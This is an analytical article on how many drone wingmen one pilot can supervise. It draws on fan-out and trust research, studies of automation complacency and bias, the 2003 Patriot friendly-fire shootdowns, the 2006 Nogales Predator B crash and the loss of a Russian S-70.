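Researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle at once "fan-out". In 2003, two computer scientists, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimated it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again. The formula is

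fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a wingman can work alone for 60 seconds, and the pilot needs 15 seconds to look at its situation, make a decision and give an order. Fan-out is then (60 + 15) / 15 = 5. She spends 15 seconds on each of the five wingmen, and when she finishes with the fifth, the first has been alone for 60 seconds and needs her again. If she had six, each would have to wait 15 seconds for her every round.

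Most of an interaction is thinking, which is hard to time. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which machine to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into a command. They thought understanding the situation probably limited fan-out most. A pilot who turns from a wingman searching in the north to one low on fuel in the south has to work out where the second aircraft is, what it has detected and what she last told it to do. A better touchscreen helps her give the order faster but may not help her understand the situation any sooner. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, notes that many existing displays scatter this information among camera feeds, status panels and flat maps.

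Each interaction also tends to take longer as the number of machines grows, because the operator has more to search through and remember. If supervising five wingmen raises the pilot's interaction time from 15 seconds to 20, her fan-out is only four. Software could choose the next wingman for her, but she might then need longer to understand why that aircraft needs help. The software could also choose badly. In Olsen and Goodrich's example, software that looks for lack of progress keeps sending the operator back to a robot with a bad wheel, when she would do better to abandon it.

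A high fan-out doesn't always mean the machine is good, because designers can raise it just by slowing a robot down, which lengthens its neglect time. A pilot could leave a wingman circling in safe airspace for an hour, but it would contribute nothing to the fight.

### Checking, waiting and simultaneous failures

The estimate of five is an upper limit. To reach it, the pilot would have to notice every problem at once, no two wingmen could need her at the same time, and she could do nothing else. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting for their operator:

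fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With no waiting, this gives the same answer as the original formula. The table shows how quickly the number falls in the invented example, with times in seconds.

| What happens | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes smoothly | 60 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| The pilot spends 10 more seconds checking each wingman's work | 60 | 25 | 0 | 3.4 |
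| She distrusts the wingmen and returns to each after 30 seconds | 30 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Each wingman waits 15 seconds for her | 60 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| All three problems occur | 30 | 25 | 15 | 1.75 |

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The drones followed planned routes, but the operators had to revise the plans when threats or targets changed, seven times in an easy half-hour session and 13 times in a hard one. The researchers compared four levels of software help, with three people using each.

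The drones spent an average of 264 seconds waiting because the operator had not noticed they needed help, 82 seconds waiting while an operator worked on their problem, and 35 seconds queuing behind another drone. A problem counted as unnoticed only if the operator was not busy with another task, so most of the waiting happened when an operator was free to help. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so these figures don't translate directly into seconds in a cockpit.

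When Cummings and Mitchell included the waiting, their estimates of fan-out in the hard session fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the version of the software. Drops of that size would reduce five wingmen to about three at best and fewer than two at worst. The percentages are rough because only three people used each version. But the estimate fell by 36% even for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired their weapons by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

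One scheduling aid seems to have backfired. It highlighted future periods when several drones would need the operator at once and suggested rescheduling some targets. Operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing. In the hard session, their drones spent significantly more time with unnoticed problems than drones in the most automated version.

Simultaneous problems cause delays even when the operator notices every one. If jamming disrupts all five wingmen in the example at once, the pilot helps the first immediately, but the fifth waits a minute. At 600 miles per hour, it flies ten miles in that time. Wingmen that run the same software are especially likely to have problems at the same time. An average neglect time of 60 seconds does not measure this risk, because the average is the same whether the problems arrive one by one or all at once.

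### Trust and neglect time

Olsen and Goodrich found that people who trusted a robot less intervened sooner, which shortened its neglect time (how long it was left alone) even though the robot was just as capable. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson, Goodrich and colleagues therefore split neglect time into how long a robot can work by itself and how long the person thinks it can. They found that the two most common models of fan-out (how many robots one person can handle) gave estimates that were too high. The more a person misjudged a robot's ability, the further the number of robots they handled fell below the maximum.

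In the example, each wingman can work alone for 60 seconds, so the pilot can handle five. If she distrusts them and thinks each can manage only 30 seconds, she has time for only three. If she overtrusts them and thinks each can manage 120 seconds, she may take on nine, since (120 + 15) / 15 = 9. Each of the nine will then spend 60 of every 135 seconds needing help that she doesn't know it needs. Calibrated trust gets her closest to the real limit of five, so she wastes less of the wingmen's ability without taking on more aircraft than she can supervise.

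### Three to eight wingmen

Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that past proposals have ranged from three to eight wingmen for each crewed fighter. It isn't clear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage. In the October 2026 flight, the F-22 pilot directed only one. Stassis (2026) describes that pilot as an airborne "quarterback" in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*.

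Eight has some precedent. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations in which one operator controlled as many as 12 uncrewed aircraft, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives a range of eight to twelve robots from previous work. But Cummings and Mitchell's participants sat at a four-screen workstation and had no aircraft of their own to fly. They also cite several studies in which operators' performance dropped markedly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay below that level, a pilot could supervise only 70% of the theoretical fan-out, or 3.5 wingmen in the example, even if she spent no time on her own jet.

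If flying and fighting in her own jet takes half her time, she has time for at most 2.5 wingmen. With 15 seconds for each interaction, she could direct three only if each could work alone for 75 seconds, and eight only if each could work alone for 225 seconds, or nearly four minutes. Working alone that long might be easy on a long patrol, but it would be much harder in a fight, where the pilot in the example mission had only twenty seconds to check two target labels.

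Commanding wingmen in groups is probably the best way to reach the higher ratios. If one 15-second order covers three wingmen, the pilot can give five such orders in 75 seconds and direct fifteen aircraft. But across three experiments in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) found that operators who needed group commands to handle large numbers of machines also saw less of what each one was doing and had less control over it. A pilot who sends three wingmen to search an area may not notice that one is using the wrong boundary.

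Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned at a training and simulation conference on December 1, 2026, that linking all the aircraft and sensors together could end up "drowning people in the data", Trevithick reported. He compared the ideal control system to a phone, extremely complex inside but simple to use. Software would combine data from many sensors, and the pilot's decision about where to point and what to shoot would be largely intuitive.

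Cropsey gave no measurements, but his warning fits the research. Each extra wingman gives the pilot more sensor data to understand but no more time to understand it. A simple display would help by shortening each interaction, but designers simplify displays by leaving things out. If the pilot sees only the word "hostile", she can act on it in a second but has no way of knowing that one wingman's radar disagreed with the other two. A display could show the data only when the sensors disagree, though this would not help if they were all wrong in the same way.

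Cropsey also wanted the trial and error to happen in simulators before pilots risked their lives. This is good advice for measuring fan-out, because experimenters can add wingmen one at a time until performance stops improving. Olsen and Goodrich describe this as one of two ways to measure fan-out. The other is to give a person more machines than she can use and count how many are working well at any moment.

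### Does one faulty wingman lower trust in all of them?

A pilot with several wingmen may also transfer her distrust of one to the others. Psychologists have found this "pull-down effect" in the laboratory. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, had people monitor eight gauges for faults, with an automated aid for each gauge. Seven of the aids were always right and one was right 70% of the time. The faulty aid made people rely less on the seven perfect ones, and the effect was stronger when it gave false alarms than when it missed faults. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* reports that when the oxygen masks malfunctioned, airline passengers' trust in most of the aircraft's other automated devices fell nearly as much as their trust in the masks.

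The pull-down effect would waste a lead pilot's limited attention. Suppose four wingmen each send her ten target labels, and one gets three wrong while the others make no mistakes. She has time to check ten labels. If she checks all ten from the faulty wingman, she catches all three errors. If she distrusts all four equally and spreads her checks evenly among them, she catches fewer than one error on average.

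Sometimes, though, a fault in one aircraft should make the pilot trust the others less. The seven good aids in the gauge experiment were perfect, so people were wrong to distrust them. But two FQ-42As have the same autopilot design, so if one miscalculates its own weight, the pilot has good reason to worry about the other. Damage to one aircraft's radar gives her no such reason. She needs to know what caused a fault to judge which other aircraft to distrust.

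Joseph Lyons, Janine Mator and colleagues tested whether the effect occurs among fighter pilots in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* (2024), which PsyPost describes in detail. Thirteen active and retired pilots, with experience in aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35, each flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator. In each scenario, they monitored four CCAs, reported any odd behaviour and chose one to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included one faulty CCA, and the other two had none. Each pilot therefore saw four faulty CCAs, twelve reliable ones that flew with a faulty one, and eight in faultless groups.

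The pilots did not trust the reliable CCAs significantly less when one CCA in the group was faulty. They reported a significantly higher workload with the faulty aircraft than with the reliable ones. Pilots who trusted a CCA more tended to report less workload, but this doesn't show that trust made the work easier, since pilots trust a well-behaved CCA more and also don't need to watch it as closely.

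Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out the possibility that a faulty wingman lowers pilots' trust in the others. If the average drop were half a point on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of one point among pilots, a study of this size would fail to find a statistically significant drop about six times in ten. Having each pilot judge 24 aircraft makes that pilot's average more precise, but it does not make the group more representative of other pilots. The study is better evidence against a very large effect, which 13 pilots probably would have revealed. Lyons told PsyPost that the sample was small and that other researchers needed to repeat the work.

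The task may also have made it easier to judge the four CCAs separately, because the pilots' job was to look for errors in each one. Lyons attributes the pull-down effect to a mental shortcut, and people may be more likely to take shortcuts when they don't have time to judge every machine separately. A pilot who is evading a missile while four wingmen request instructions might decide that "the drones are acting up" without considering each one.

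The researchers had also given some groups of CCAs different names and suggested that they had different abilities, in case this helped pilots tell them apart. It made no clear difference, perhaps because the mission didn't require pilots to use those abilities. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fights On* (2025) describes another cockpit experiment on whether similarity among uncrewed aircraft affects how well pilots make decisions. Researchers in that experiment recorded pilots' brain activity and interactions with the aircraft, but had not reported results by spring 2025. Mixed groups could slow pilots down even if they prevent confusion. Olsen and Goodrich point out that operators take longer to switch between different kinds of robot because they have to remember what each can do.

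Even if distrust doesn't spread, a faulty wingman leaves the pilot less time for the others. If it takes 30 seconds of her time in every 75, the remaining 45 are enough for three other wingmen instead of four. She may trust the fourth completely and still have no time to give it orders. Sending the faulty wingman home would often be better than trying to keep it useful, as with the robot that had a bad wheel.

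### Distrust and micromanagement

Scielzo and Lin studied a busier version of the lead pilot's job in their simulated attack on enemy air defences. Participants gave the CCAs orders on a tablet while flying the F-16 simulator. A software score above 80% for a contact was a recommendation to attack, and participants who doubted it could check each CCA's readings. In half of the missions, some fishing boats in the area turned hostile, and participants also had to steer around them.

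Participants followed more recommendations and correctly identified more contacts when the software started out accurate than when it started out misleading. The trust they reported in a questionnaire after each mission correlated moderately with how many contacts they identified correctly (0.41) and how many recommendations they followed (0.48). This is weak evidence that trust improved their performance, because good recommendations would have raised all three. The running trust score they gave during the missions did not correlate significantly with performance.

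The results on workload were mixed. In one mission with hostile boats, the first three recommendations were misleading and the last two were accurate. People who reported a higher workload in that mission followed fewer recommendations and identified fewer contacts correctly. Scielzo and Lin found no such pattern in the other missions, and they suspect that the boats didn't keep people busy enough. But in the Army experiment by Ranes and colleagues, busier aviators followed more of the software's prompts. Overload may therefore make some people ignore the software and others go along with it, perhaps depending on whether checking a recommendation is more work than accepting it.

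Scielzo and Lin also write that a pilot whose CCAs fall short of her expectations may distrust them, work harder and micromanage them, which makes the whole team perform worse. They take this from earlier research and did not test it in their own experiment. It is plausible because Olsen and Goodrich found that distrustful operators step in sooner. In the fan-out example, a pilot who returns to each wingman after 30 seconds instead of 60 can handle three wingmen instead of five. If her own jet takes half her time, she can handle one and a half.

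Micromanagement could then lead to more micromanagement. While the pilot corrects a route that was already good enough, another wingman may wait too long for an order and miss its target. If she blames that wingman, she will watch it more closely next time and leave the others unattended for longer. Researchers could test this by counting how often pilots override software that is carrying out its orders correctly, and recording what the other wingmen were waiting for at the time.

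## When do operators trust automation too much?

Micromanaging good wingmen wastes a lead pilot's time, but trusting them too much may let through an error that kills someone. Researchers have mostly studied overtrust through two kinds of behaviour. Automation complacency is monitoring a machine less when it has usually worked, and automation bias is following a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. A complacent pilot doesn't check a wingman's track for ten minutes and misses that it is drifting towards a missile battery. A pilot with automation bias may be looking straight at her display, but she reads the word "hostile" and approves the shot without opening the radar data that contradict it.

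### Experiments on monitoring and advice

In the best-known experiment on complacency, from 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had 24 people track a target and manage fuel by hand on a computer while software monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The software missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. Its reliability stayed constant for half of the participants and switched between good and poor every ten minutes for the rest.

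Participants caught about 82% of the malfunctions that the software missed when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, 16 people had nothing to do except watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all the failures. So people can monitor a machine well for a while, but they tend to stop when it performs steadily and other work needs their attention. A lead pilot with a steady wingman is in that position for most of a flight. Her wingman would also fail far less often than this software, which missed at least one malfunction in eight, so she would get fewer reminders to keep monitoring it.

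Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the standard experiment on automation bias in 1999. Eighty students did a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right, and half of them also had an automated aid that told them when to act. The researchers warned them that the aid was not perfect. Out of 100 events, it missed six and gave wrong advice about another six. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed it was wrong.

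These failure rates are alarming, but the aid reduced overall accuracy only slightly. If the students who had it got the other 88 events right, they handled about 94 of the 100 correctly. Students without it would have handled 97 if their accuracy was the same throughout. The aid made students slightly worse because the task was easy enough to do well without it. In a harder task, the same habit of following the aid could improve overall accuracy while still letting through most of the aid's errors.

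Professionals also trust automation too much. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots received a false warning of an engine fire while their other instruments showed a normal engine. All of them shut the engine down. About two-thirds later remembered seeing other signs of a fire, though none had appeared.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, argues that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. The review found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure complacency and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

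Other work is a little more encouraging. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. Letting people see a machine make mistakes therefore seems to help, although just telling them it can be wrong may do little.

People's knowledge of AI also affects how much they trust it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. These were members of the public answering a survey, so the pattern may not hold for trained crews.

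Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection, which applies to the 1993 experiment. An operator who divides her attention as well as possible among several tasks will still miss some failures, because she can't look at everything at once. Missed failures alone therefore don't prove complacency, and researchers also have to work out how often she should have looked.

### When a check is worth making

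A simple calculation gives a rough answer. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the machine is wrong, d is the chance that the check exposes the error, L is the loss it would prevent, and c is the cost of checking. The loss and the cost have to be in the same unit, such as seconds of the pilot's time.

Suppose a wingman proposes a search route, and a bad route would waste two hours (7,200 seconds). If the software gets 0.2% of routes wrong and a check catches 80% of the bad ones, each check saves an average of 0.002 × 0.8 × 7,200, or 11.5 seconds. The table shows how this saving changes with the failure rate and the time a bad route wastes.

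| Failure probability | Chance of catching the error | Loss in seconds | Most a check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 80% | 7,200 | 11.5 seconds |
| 0.1% | 80% | 7,200 | 5.8 seconds |
| 0.01% | 80% | 1,000,000 | 80 seconds |

A pilot who skips a 15-second check in the first case is relying on the software sensibly. Over 1,000 routes, she saves 15,000 seconds of checking and loses about 11,500 to errors she would have caught. She will eventually accept a bad route that she could have spotted, and an investigator who looks only at that flight may call her complacent. That criticism would be more justified if the check took five seconds, because skipping it would then save only 5,000 seconds.

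Operators trust the software too much when they underestimate p, its error rate. A pilot who wrongly believes that it gets only 0.05% of routes wrong will value a check at 2.9 seconds and skip it if it takes five. A pilot who knows the true rate may skip the same check without overtrusting the software if she needs those five seconds to evade a missile.

The third row is the hardest for a pilot to learn from experience. A loss of one million seconds is about eleven and a half days, and a friendly aircraft is worth far more than that. Even after 1,000 correct labels in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and a check would then be worth 40 minutes. She can't tell from her own record with the software whether to spend 80 seconds or 40 minutes on a check, so she needs test data from the engineers.

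In combat, checking the software can also be dangerous because it takes time. If the software has correctly identified an incoming missile, a crew that spends too long checking may die. Patriot crews had to decide whether to take that risk in 2003.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units made 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). The two friendly aircraft shootdowns killed three airmen. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, led the Army Research Laboratory's review of the human factors behind them.

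The first victim was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of March 22. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why Patriot's software labeled it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software classified targets partly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types used worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent.

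The crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that the same installation had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before.

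The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had failed without the aircrew's knowledge, most likely because it lost power. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query, which all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so its crew had to reach headquarters through another battery's radio and saw less of the surrounding air traffic.

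After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired, but they left the software in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that on April 2, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready". He meant for them to prepare to fire, but in automatic mode a ready launcher needed no further order, and the system engaged at once. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

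Central Command's findings differ on where the error began. Its summary, as given in a news story copied by the AI Incident Database, attributes the shootdown to a battery and a command centre that both mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that investigators had little hope of settling the details because the battalion's data recorders weren't working. Robert Riggs, a television reporter, had lived with the battalion before and during the invasion, but he left the battery before the shootdown and relied on unnamed Army sources for his account of it.

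### Overtrust, training and design

There is good evidence that overtrust contributed to the Tornado's loss. The RAF board found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have corrected its error by reclassifying the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crews also had reason to expect errors. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared some 41,000 coalition sorties with the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. If the software mislabelled one sortie in 4,000 as a missile, it would produce about ten false missile labels alongside nine correct ones, so more than half of its missile labels would be wrong.

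In practice, two of the 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. At that rate, a check that caught 80% of errors would have been worthwhile even if the delay carried a risk of up to about 15% of an equally bad loss. The crews could not have known the error rate in advance, and the rules let them fire in self-defence. Central Command found no negligence by the crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

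But the Army had taught the crews to trust Patriot this much. Hawley writes that operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified targets, but that operators' training never covered this. The crews had practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". According to an internal report that Riggs describes, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but the Army did not tell the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

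Overtrust explains less of the F/A-18's loss. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready had not yet decided to fire. Either he didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode, or he forgot what his order would do in that mode. Someone with perfectly calibrated trust in the missile label could have made the same mistake. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he didn't abort the shot after launch, but Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias. If the system had still required someone to approve the target, the crew would probably have had time for the second look that their commanders wanted.

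The battalion didn't trust Patriot blindly either. Before the invasion, Riggs saw its soldiers watching what looked like a missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. False tracks became so common that the battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon, whose trainer couldn't reproduce them for practice. But Riggs's sources said the track on April 2 didn't look like the earlier false ones, and several batteries appeared to confirm it, though their agreement was weak evidence if interference had affected all their radars.

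The crew could have opened a page of data showing whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles south, another battery was ordered to fire at a second apparent missile, which was the other F/A-18 in White's pair. Its officers had more time, so they waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, the battery that had shot White down saw 15 apparent missiles at once, which were also friendly aircraft if Riggs's sources were right. The battery held its fire because its officers no longer trusted the system.

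Hawley considers the crews' overreliance on automation a major cause of both shootdowns, but traces it to earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. He had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, so he has some stake in this explanation, but the RAF board and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and automation. Overtrust was probably one of several necessary causes of the Tornado shootdown, since a working transponder would also have saved the aircraft. The hidden effect of the "ready" order was a more direct cause of the F/A-18 shootdown than overtrust was.

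The military's first response was to trust the system too little. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, and Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so nobody was harmed by the decision. The Defense Science Board accepted that defending against a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system, but wanted operators to have more control when many friendly aircraft were flying.

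The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, described in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. This prevents a launcher from firing because someone made it ready, but it helps much less when a crew will consent to whatever the display shows. The Army also began teaching operators to question the software's labels, and included cases like those of 2003 in their training. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not substantially longer than before, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

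### Helping pilots decide when to look

Another approach is to help pilots direct their attention while they work. Kyle Smith and Thomas Schnell tested this in real aircraft for a 2026 paper partly funded by DARPA's ACE program. Pilots did other combat tasks during live manoeuvres while software supposedly flew the aircraft. The researchers measured the pilots' gaze, head position, workload, performance and trust with and without a new attention-calibration system.

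Smith and Schnell report that pilots using the system performed their tasks better, trusted the software more and had a lower workload. This combination is promising because extra monitoring usually takes time from other work. In the checking calculation, a good attention aid could raise d by directing the pilot to the right place, and lower c by sparing her a search. If it cut the time for a check from 15 seconds to eight, a check worth 11.5 seconds would become worth making.

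The paper's abstract gives the direction of these changes but no sample size or effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the gains were large enough to matter in a squadron. It also doesn't compare the pilots' trust with the software's reliability, which is needed to judge whether that trust was better calibrated. The agents' control was only simulated, so, as with the earlier Iowa flights, there is doubt about what the pilots were trusting.

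Higher trust could still have been justified. Suppose a pilot notices half of an agent's dangerous manoeuvres in time without the aid and 80% with it. She is right to feel safer with the aid, because fewer errors get past her. But the agent makes as many errors as before, so if she concludes that it flies better, she will trust it too much when the aid is off. She might also become complacent about the aid and look only where it points.

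An older simulator study tested more clearly whether such help improves decisions. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots an aid that advised them how to respond to ice on the aircraft. Some knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updated estimate had fewer stalls caused by ice. They could follow the aid when it was likely to be right and reconsider when it wasn't, as calibrated trust should allow.

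Researchers could test an attention aid for fighter pilots in a similar way by planting errors in the agent's flying, including some that the aid doesn't flag. The aid is helping if pilots catch more of the flagged errors and no fewer of the unflagged ones than before. If they report more trust but catch fewer unflagged errors, some of their complacency has shifted from the agent to the aid.

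## What goes wrong when control changes hands?

A pilot who catches a wingman's error in time may still have to take control from its software, and that handover can itself cause an accident. A handover is a transfer of control between a human and a machine, or between two human controllers. Whoever takes over needs the authority to command the aircraft, controls set to match what it is doing, and enough knowledge of the situation to choose the next command. A handover fails when any of these is late or missing.

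### Four kinds of handover

In a handover from machine to human, the person usually gets control before she understands the situation. Suppose a wingman's software can't find a route around a new missile battery and prompts the lead pilot for one. It can give her control at once and show her the current heading, height and speed, so that her first order doesn't conflict with a turn already under way. But she still has to work out for herself where the wingman is, what threatens it and how much fuel it has left.

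When a human hands control to the machine, the software is ready immediately, but it has only the information that its sensors detect and people have entered. If the pilot steered the wingman away from a friendly helicopter that only she had seen, the software may turn straight back towards it. It may also use an outdated setting, such as a minimum height that was safe over the last valley but is too low for this one.

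One controller may also pass an aircraft to another. A ground operator might launch a wingman and then give it to a lead pilot, such as one of the F-22 pilots who have directed uncrewed jets in trials. They have to agree on when command changes, or both may send orders, or neither may. The new controller's switch settings have to match the old one's. The outgoing controller also has to pass on any concerns, which may not appear on any display.

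When the radio link fails unexpectedly, authority passes without a briefing to the instructions that planners loaded before take-off, with whatever settings they last had. The pilot's information about the wingman and the wingman's orders then become increasingly out of date. If the link returns, the pilot has to take over an aircraft that has been acting alone, possibly for several minutes.

### The crash near Nogales

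A US border patrol drone crashed in 2006 after two bad handovers within a few minutes. It was the first uncrewed aircraft accident that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency for transport accidents, had investigated. The agency issued 22 safety recommendations as a result (NTSB, 2007).

The drone was a Predator B, which General Atomics built and flew for US Customs and Border Protection. The pilot and a camera operator sat at two nearly identical consoles in a ground station in Arizona. Either console could fly the aircraft, but NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains that one lever on each console had a different function depending on which console was in control. At the console in control, pushing the lever forward opened the engine's fuel valve, and the middle position closed it. At the other console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and operators normally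 left it in the middle.

Early on April 25, the pilot's console froze, so he decided to fly from the camera console. The checklist required him to first match the camera console's levers to those on his own console, and to have a pilot in each seat. He was alone, and he neither used the checklist nor matched the levers. He later said he had been in a hurry.

The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) uses recorded data to reconstruct what followed. Control moved to the camera console at 3:32:57 a.m. The console's lever was in the middle position, so the fuel valve closed. An engine-out warning appeared at 3:33:01, and the last data from the aircraft arrived at 3:35:03. The engine could restart in flight once the lever was forward, so the pilot had up to two minutes to move it, which would probably have saved the aircraft.

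The pilot didn't know that the engine had stopped. The camera console's main display did not normally show engine data, because camera operators don't need them. The warning appeared on a lower screen among several other warnings, in no order of urgency, and every fault set off the same tone. A technician heard the tone and thought it was about the satellite link. The pilot saw that the drone was losing height, but he concluded that the second console had frozen too, when it was actually working and the aircraft was responding to it.

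The crew then made a second handover, this time from human to machine. The technician cut the radio link so that the drone would begin its lost-link routine, which should have made it climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set course. But the routine required a working engine. The drone glided down until hills blocked the signal, and the crew could not reach it again. To save its battery, it had also shut down its satellite link and the transponder that reported its height to air traffic controllers.

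The pilot had phoned an instructor, who arrived just after the technician cut the link. The instructor saw that the levers were in the wrong positions. The drone hit the ground within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

Even if the engine had been working, the routine might have taken the drone to the wrong altitude. The pilot who prepared the flight had entered an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, although the drone's reserved airspace ran from 14,000 to 16,000 feet. The NTSB found that pilots did not understand what would happen if they did not raise this setting after take-off. A drone that descended to 9,000 feet could meet other aircraft, and its crew would find it harder to regain the link.

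The NTSB blamed the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor, though the border agency had required one to be in the station. It also listed the repeated console failures, poor maintenance and weak oversight as factors. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no such lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. His training record showed he had not completed the modules on handovers.

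The accident was also foreseeable. The station's log recorded 16 frozen consoles in under five months, so pilots were likely to need this handover urgently. In 2004, the engine of a very similar Coast Guard drone had shut down the same way, but its crew restarted it. After the Nogales crash, engineers proposed blocking any transfer while the lever positions didn't match. That is safer than a checklist because it works even when the pilot forgets. But it would need an override in case a frozen console can't report its lever positions.

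### The loss of a Russian S-70

On October 5, 2024, people in eastern Ukraine filmed what looked like a Russian jet destroying a Russian drone. The BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reports that the wreckage was from an S-70, a fighter-sized stealth drone that Russia designed to work with its crewed Su-57. The S-70 had flown uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory, according to RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024). Forces News' *Russia shooting down its own drone an expensive and embarrassing failure* reports that British defence intelligence judged that Russia had probably lost control of the drone, tried everything to regain it and waited until the last moment to shoot it down.

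If that is right, the lost link was not the only problem. A drone that turned for home when it lost contact would have flown east, but the S-70 was flying west. Analysts suspected Ukrainian jamming. Jamming the link could explain why the drone stopped obeying commands, but not why any stored instructions failed to bring it back. Jamming may also have disrupted its navigation, a fault may have damaged its flight controls, or nobody may have loaded suitable instructions.

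There is no public investigation to settle this, and the accounts conflict. Unnamed Russian officials said the S-70 had malfunctioned on a test flight and the accompanying jet shot it down for safety. But Jennings points out in *Ukraine conflict* that the wreckage included munitions, which suggests a combat mission. A former senior US Air Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine* said the two aircraft were not working as a team. He thought it more likely that Russia had sent the jet after a drone that was already out of control.

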